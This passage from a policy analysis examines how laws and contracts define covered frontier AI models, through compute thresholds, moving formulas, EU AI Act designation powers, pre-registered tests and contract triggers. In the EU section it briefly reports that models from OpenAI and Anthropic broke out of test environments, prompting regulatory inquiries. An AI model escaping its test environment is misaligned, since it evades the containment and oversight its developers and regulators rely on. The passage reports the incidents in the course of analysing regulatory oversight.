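A definition that covers no existing system can still be acceptable if the drafter explains why it covers none. At a briefing in October 2023, an official gave a rough forecast of when systems would reach the threshold in Biden's AI executive order. A written forecast published with the order would have given critics a date on which to ask whether the threshold needed changing.

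### More than one way in

Version 3 works because it covers any model that meets either condition. Heim and Koessler similarly suggest pairing training compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, and with the number of users to catch the most widely used ones. According to *Legal Considerations*, even a measure closely related to compute, such as the number of parameters, can be a useful backup.

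Each alternative criterion in a definition gives developers something else to monitor and may cover harmless models. The criteria also become measurable at different times, so a duty to protect a model from theft during training can't depend on a test of the finished model. A rule with several criteria needs to specify when duties begin under each one, and to give developers time to comply if a finished model performs better than they expected.

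If a capability condition covers models that "can" help a novice make a weapon, a developer might argue that it excludes a model trained to refuse such requests. The broad definition in Biden's executive order addressed this argument by covering models even when developers gave users a version with safeguards.

An equivalence clause covers models that reach the same ability with less compute. The one that California's legislature dropped from SB 1047 compared new models with a model nobody had built. A better clause would name an existing reference model, the tests, the tools allowed and how much compute a model may use while answering. It would still leave some uncertainty near the threshold, and small developers would have to run the tests to find out whether it covered their models. A safe harbour can reduce that burden, for example by requiring nothing more of developers whose models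 score below a set level on a cheap preliminary test.

In the United States, an agency also needs clear authority to turn such a clause into numbers. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of an energy law that regulated "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the law ambiguous and accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), so a court would now decide for itself which reading was better. An agency that announced in 2028 that "similar performance" meant 10^25 operations could face a similar lawsuit and would be more likely to lose, unless the statute had expressly told it to set the figure.

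### Lines that move

A threshold can also change by formula. One option lowers it as training becomes more efficient:

T_t = T_0 / a^t,

where T_0 is the original threshold, *a* is the yearly gain in efficiency and t is the number of years since adoption. With T_0 = 10^26 and a = 3, the threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. If efficiency really grows sixfold a year, the threshold will be four times too high by then, because the error doubles annually.

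The other option sets the threshold at a fraction *s* of the largest existing training run:

T_t = s × C_max.

If the threshold is *s* times the number of operations used in the largest run, the class has at least one member for any *s* below 1. For example, if the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations and *s* = 0.1, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25.

These formulas usually move the threshold in opposite directions. If the largest run grows fourfold in a year, the second threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, and a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations leaves the class even though it is just as capable as before. The efficiency formula suits a rule about a fixed level of danger, while a share of the largest run suits a rule about the largest and least familiar models. Since the largest model is no longer always the most capable, a rule aimed at the frontier would do better to measure how far a model's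 test scores are from the best.

Developers keep their compute figures secret, so none of them could calculate the second threshold alone. The regulator would have to publish it on a fixed day each year.

Without a formula, an American agency normally has to propose a new definition, invite comments, respond to them and then wait before the definition takes effect. *Legal Considerations* estimates that this takes several months to several years, and a White House review of major rules typically adds several months. If the process took eighteen months and efficiency tripled each year, the new threshold would be out of date by a factor of about five (3^1.5) on the day it took effect. Congress can shorten the procedure or set a deadline. Agencies can also skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on chip sales to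 China.

*Legal Considerations* also describes a definition that uses no number and depends on what regulators already understand. American chemicals law works this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that manufacturers have made in the country, and any substance not on the list counts as new and needs permission. Under a similar rule for AI, every model more advanced than those the regulator had examined would be covered until its risks were familiar. The definition would therefore cover a system whenever someone built a more advanced model. But someone would have to decide when a model had become familiar, and a slow regulator could keep harmless products covered for years.

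### Covering the developer

A rule or contract can define which companies it covers and then apply its duties to everything they build. A developer already known to be at the frontier then can't escape those duties by releasing an efficient model below the compute threshold or by dividing work among several training runs. California's SB 53 takes this approach for some duties, and Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would do so with conditions based on spending and revenue.

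A definition based on company size would technically cover even a large company's small translation or spam-filtering models, but a drafter can limit the duties to models above a modest threshold. It could also miss a young laboratory that has an excellent model before it is large enough to qualify. It therefore works better as a second way to qualify, alongside a model-based definition, than as a replacement for one. A company near the size cutoff could also move in and out of coverage each year unless the rule continues to cover it for some time after it last qualified.

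### How the EU combines a presumption with a designation power

The EU AI Act combines several of these remedies. It presumes that a model above the threshold of 10^25 operations meets Article 51's capability condition, which is enough to bring the model into the systemic-risk class. Tests or a Commission decision can also bring in a model below the threshold.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition or learning that it will meet it. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^25 operations therefore can't wait until training is over to give notice. With the notification, it may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A provider whose expensive training run produced a weak model would have a plausible case. If the arguments are not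 well enough supported, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

The presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to produce the evidence and has any doubt counted against them. Under a plain capability test, the regulator would have to gather evidence about a model that only its developer fully understands. The drawback of the presumption is that developers of harmless models above the threshold also have to do the paperwork.

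The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces. They include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, the amount of training compute, performance on capability tests and the number of users. The Commission's preliminary view is that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. A model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations could therefore enter the class because of what it can do as an agent, which a count of training operations does not measure.

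A designated provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only with new, detailed and objective reasons. The Commission can also update the Annex XIII criteria. It must publish a current list of the models in the class, subject to trade secret protection. Keeping such a list current requires the regulator to continue checking which models the definition covers after the law is in force.

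These powers have had little time to work. The Commission could not evaluate models, restrict access to them or impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million until 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The scientific panel dates only from June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from late November, describes how the panel contributed to information requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke out of test environments. It mentions no designation. The Commission did not need one to reach OpenAI, whose leading models had exceeded 10^25 operations since GPT-4.

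Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. A model can meet every compute and capability condition in a law and still fall outside it if the law applies only from a later stage of the model's life. Drafters therefore have another reason to include unreleased models on their list.

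The Act also depends heavily on what companies report. An open letter to European leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complains that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. They have some reason to worry, since Bertuzzi reported that an AI Office official said in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, though the Office could not yet compel them to.

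The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the 10^25 threshold as under review. If the Commission raised it, capable models between the old and new thresholds would no longer be presumed to belong to the class, and the regulator would have to rely much more on testing and designation to keep them in it.

### Protecting the determination

A well-worded definition achieves little if the developer can choose the evidence afterwards. A rule can require the developer to register its tests before training, along with the tools, the computing budget and the scores that would bring the model under the definition. The developer could add tests later, because new dangers appear and test questions leak, but it could not drop any. OpenAI suspected such a leak when it built a second exploit test for Astra.

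Outside assessors can then check the results if they have access to the model without its safeguards and to the developer's records. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on who should qualify and how independent they must be. In its *Call for participants*, the Commission's AI Office also asked experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations, which would presumably place assessors inside the developer. Deep access risks exposing trade secrets, and few people with the necessary skills are independent of the companies. The assessors should also be able to start an assessment themselves, unlike OpenAI and Microsoft's expert panel on AGI, which could only verify a declaration that OpenAI had chosen to make.

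The burden of proof can change the result even when everyone agrees on the test. Say a model fails at a dangerous task in all of 20 attempts. As with Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, the sample is too small to rule out much. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could be as high as 14%, and ruling out a 1% rate would take about 300 failures in a row (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Twenty failures look reassuring if a regulator has to prove that the model is dangerous, but a developer that has to show the rate is below 1% must pay for another 280 realistic attempts. Because this is expensive, requiring developers to prove safety makes most sense for a few severe dangers.

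To guard against last-minute amendments, a rule or company policy can also keep its old wording in force for every model already in training and apply looser wording only to models whose training starts later. Under such a policy, Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the security requirement that Anthropic weakened shortly before the model's release, and people would have had little reason to question the timing of the change.

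The drawback is that a real mistake stays in force for months. An exception could let an outside reviewer approve an urgent correction and publish the reasons. Tighter wording can also be unfair to a developer that has committed hundreds of millions of dollars under the old rules. The developer should normally get notice, unless the danger is immediate.

Whoever proposes an amendment should also rerun the coverage test and name the models that the new definition would drop. If this rule applied to the FRONTIER Act, for example, an official who raised the compute threshold would have to tell Congress which existing models the definition no longer covered. If naming the models would reveal a company's secret compute figures, the official could publish only the number of models and show the names to a legislative committee.

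### Observable triggers in contracts

Contracts in other industries often depend on uncertain future events, and lawyers have learned to prefer events that both sides can observe. A catastrophe bond is a loan whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. Some of these bonds use a physical measurement, such as wind speed, so that the parties don't have to argue about how bad the storm was. Company mergers use similar triggers in earn-outs, where the buyer pays part of the price later if the acquired business reaches agreed milestones, such as regulatory approval of a drug.

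| Trigger | What settles it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" | Somebody's judgement | Honest people disagree |
| Wind above 200 km/h at a named weather station | An instrument | The storm wrecks a town but misses the station |
| Approval by a named regulatory route | A public decision | The regulator changes the route |
| A calendar date | The calendar | It has no connection with the technology |

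Observable triggers prevent arguments about whether an event has happened, but over time they can stop matching what the parties cared about. Compute thresholds have the same weakness.

A dispute over surgical robots shows how costly it can be to tie a contract's definition to one type of regulatory approval. Holmes, Halper and colleagues (2026) recount the case in *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*. In 2019 Johnson & Johnson agreed to buy Auris Health for $3.4 billion, plus up to $2.35 billion if its devices reached ten milestones. The first milestone required a robot called iPlatform to receive "510(k)" clearance, in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA then decided that iPlatform needed a different review, meant for devices with no such equivalent.

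The trial court ruled that the new kind of approval should count as the functional equivalent of the old one. Delaware's Supreme Court disagreed in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (January 2026). The judges noted that the FDA had been publicly signalling a change of policy, so the parties could have foreseen the risk and written a term for it. Delaware courts will fill a gap left by an unforeseeable event, but they won't add protection that one side forgot to ask for.

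*Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026) advises drafters to allow for the chance that a regulator will eliminate, replace or modify the named approval. This amounts to adding an equivalence clause. An AI contract that depended on a benchmark would need the same protection, with a named body to choose a successor if the benchmark became too easy.

OpenAI and Microsoft's April 2026 terms use the easiest trigger to observe, a date: they run to fixed years, regardless of what the technology can do. Parties that still want a capability trigger could have rights change when an agreed set of tests shows the capability or on a stated date, whichever comes first. Neither side could then keep its rights indefinitely by disputing the tests.

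### When one side prevents the trigger

One party can still stop a clear trigger from happening. Under the prevention doctrine in American law, a party that wrongfully causes a condition to fail can't rely on that failure. Cadwalader's *Delaware Court Refuses to Enforce Earn-Out Condition Allegedly Frustrated by Buyer* (2026) quotes the rule from the Restatement, an influential summary of American contract law. The breach must have "contributed materially" to the failure, but the injured party doesn't have to prove that the condition would otherwise have occurred.

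In the case Cadwalader describes, a software company's sellers were to receive about $2.3 million if its recurring revenue passed a target. One new contract would have been enough to pass it, but the contract counted only if the customer paid by 31 March 2025. The sellers allege that the buyer made no effort to collect and told the customer it could cancel the invoice. In February 2026 the court let the claim go forward without deciding whether the allegations were true.

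The buyer had also argued that an accounting firm named in the contract should decide the dispute. The court held that the accountants could settle values and calculations but not questions of wrongful conduct. An expert panel on AGI would face a similar limit. It might be able to determine whether a system had passed the tests, but it would need further powers under the contract to determine whether a company had arranged for the system to fail.

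Proving that the other side prevented a condition from being met doesn't guarantee full payment. In 2018 Alexion bought Syntimmune, which was developing an antibody for rare diseases, and promised up to $800 million more if the project reached eight milestones. It also promised to make commercially reasonable efforts to reach them, but later lowered the project's priority and then ended it. The court found that the first milestone, worth $130 million, had been met and that Alexion had broken its promise on the other seven. Syntimmune's former shareholders invoked the prevention doctrine to claim the full amount. Schneider explains in *Chancery Court Applies Conditional Probability to Calculate Damages in Earnout Dispute* that the court refused because some milestones might have failed anyway.

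The court instead estimated how likely each payment had been. It multiplied conditional probabilities, because a drug needs a first patient before it can win approval, and American approval makes foreign approval more likely. In an invented example, a drug has a 60% chance of reaching a first patient, a 50% chance of American approval after that, and an 80% chance of foreign approval after both. The three milestones then have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 24%. At $100 million each, they are together worth $114 million rather than $300 million, before any discount for delay. In June 2025, the court arrived at about $180.9 million, before interest, for the seven real milestones.

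Johnson & Johnson escaped the first iPlatform milestone, but it had promised iPlatform the same level of effort it gave its own priority devices. After the purchase, it made iPlatform compete with an in-house robot, merged the two projects and removed staff bonuses tied to the milestones. The Supreme Court upheld the finding that this broke the promise on the later milestones. The final judgment came to about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that won it. *Delaware Chancery Orders Equitable Extension of Earnout Window* (2026) reports a case in which a court gave sellers more time to earn their payment after the buyer had wrongly seized control of the business. *Chancery Rejects Prevention Doctrine Argument in Breach of Contract Analysis* (2026) describes a plaintiff who tried to use the prevention doctrine to excuse its own failure to perform, and lost that argument.

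If courts had applied these principles to the AGI clause, a company that blocked a finding in bad faith could have owed a large sum, but probably not the full value of the lost rights, because the amount would have depended on how likely the finding had been. In the Alexion case, the court treated the buyer's own forecasts from shortly before the breach as the strongest evidence. Internal messages from Microsoft doubting that anyone could reach AGI would have lowered the damages, and OpenAI's confidence would have raised them. Schneider points out that parties who expect a dispute now have an incentive to record estimates that favor them.

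Laws have no automatic counterpart to this doctrine. A developer that stops training at 9 × 10^25 operations to avoid a 10^26 threshold has broken no promise. A legislature could borrow from Alexion's contract, which prohibited any action whose primary purpose was to avoid a milestone. An AI law might count several training runs as one if the developer had split them mainly to stay below the threshold. But unlike an equivalence clause, this rule would require proof of purpose, which is hard to establish, as the record on lobbying and revisions suggests. It would therefore mostly deter companies that discuss their plans in writing.

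### Are harmless models worth the trouble?

Every remedy that closes a gap may also bring in models that pose little danger. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the law then requires. Let c be the cost of a duty for one model, L the harm a dangerous model would cause, and d the chance that the duty prevents it. The duty is worth its cost if the probability p that a model is dangerous satisfies

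p > c / (d × L).

If a dangerous model would cause $1 billion of harm, and a notice and some basic tests costing $200,000 would prevent it half the time, covering a model makes sense when its chance of being dangerous exceeds 1 in 2,500. On the same assumptions, a full safety programme costing $20 million makes sense only when the chance exceeds 1 in 25. Nobody knows these probabilities well, but the gap between the two thresholds supports a wide definition for light duties and a narrow one for heavy duties, rather than a wide definition that triggers every duty.

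Critics of wide definitions are right that light duties tend to grow. A legislature that adds an audit requirement to an existing class should therefore reconsider what the class covers, because the original definition may have been reasonable only for a notice requirement.

### Legal certainty and captured agencies

A company planning a training run a year ahead needs to know which rules will apply. Moving thresholds make this harder, and designation powers make it harder still. Publishing the formula and the next year's figure in advance would remove much of the uncertainty about thresholds. A regulator could reduce the remaining uncertainty by giving binding answers before training starts, which would go further than the voluntary enquiries in President Trump's June 2026 order. Some uncertainty would remain for models near the threshold. A fixed threshold avoids this, but the quantity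 it measures matters less each year.

The worry about agencies is more serious, because agencies would run most of these remedies. An agency under pressure from industry could remove models that belong in the class or decline to designate anyone. An ambitious agency could designate products that Congress or Parliament never had in mind. *Legal Considerations* warns that a very broad power to define frontier models would let unelected officials decide whom to regulate, and that American courts might strike it down for that reason.

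An understaffed regulator can look much like a captured one to outsiders. The EU's AI Office has more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. They oversee companies with far larger technical teams.

A drafter can write a minimum class of covered models into the statute, so that the class is not empty if the agency does nothing. Before removing a model, the agency would have to publish its reasons and let others object, and a designated company would have a right to appeal. Outsiders also need a way to make the agency respond. The European Commission's *Article 90* page describes how the scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, but under Article 52 the Commission "may" designate the model and does not have to. A legislature could strengthen this check by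 requiring a written decision on every alert within a fixed number of days.
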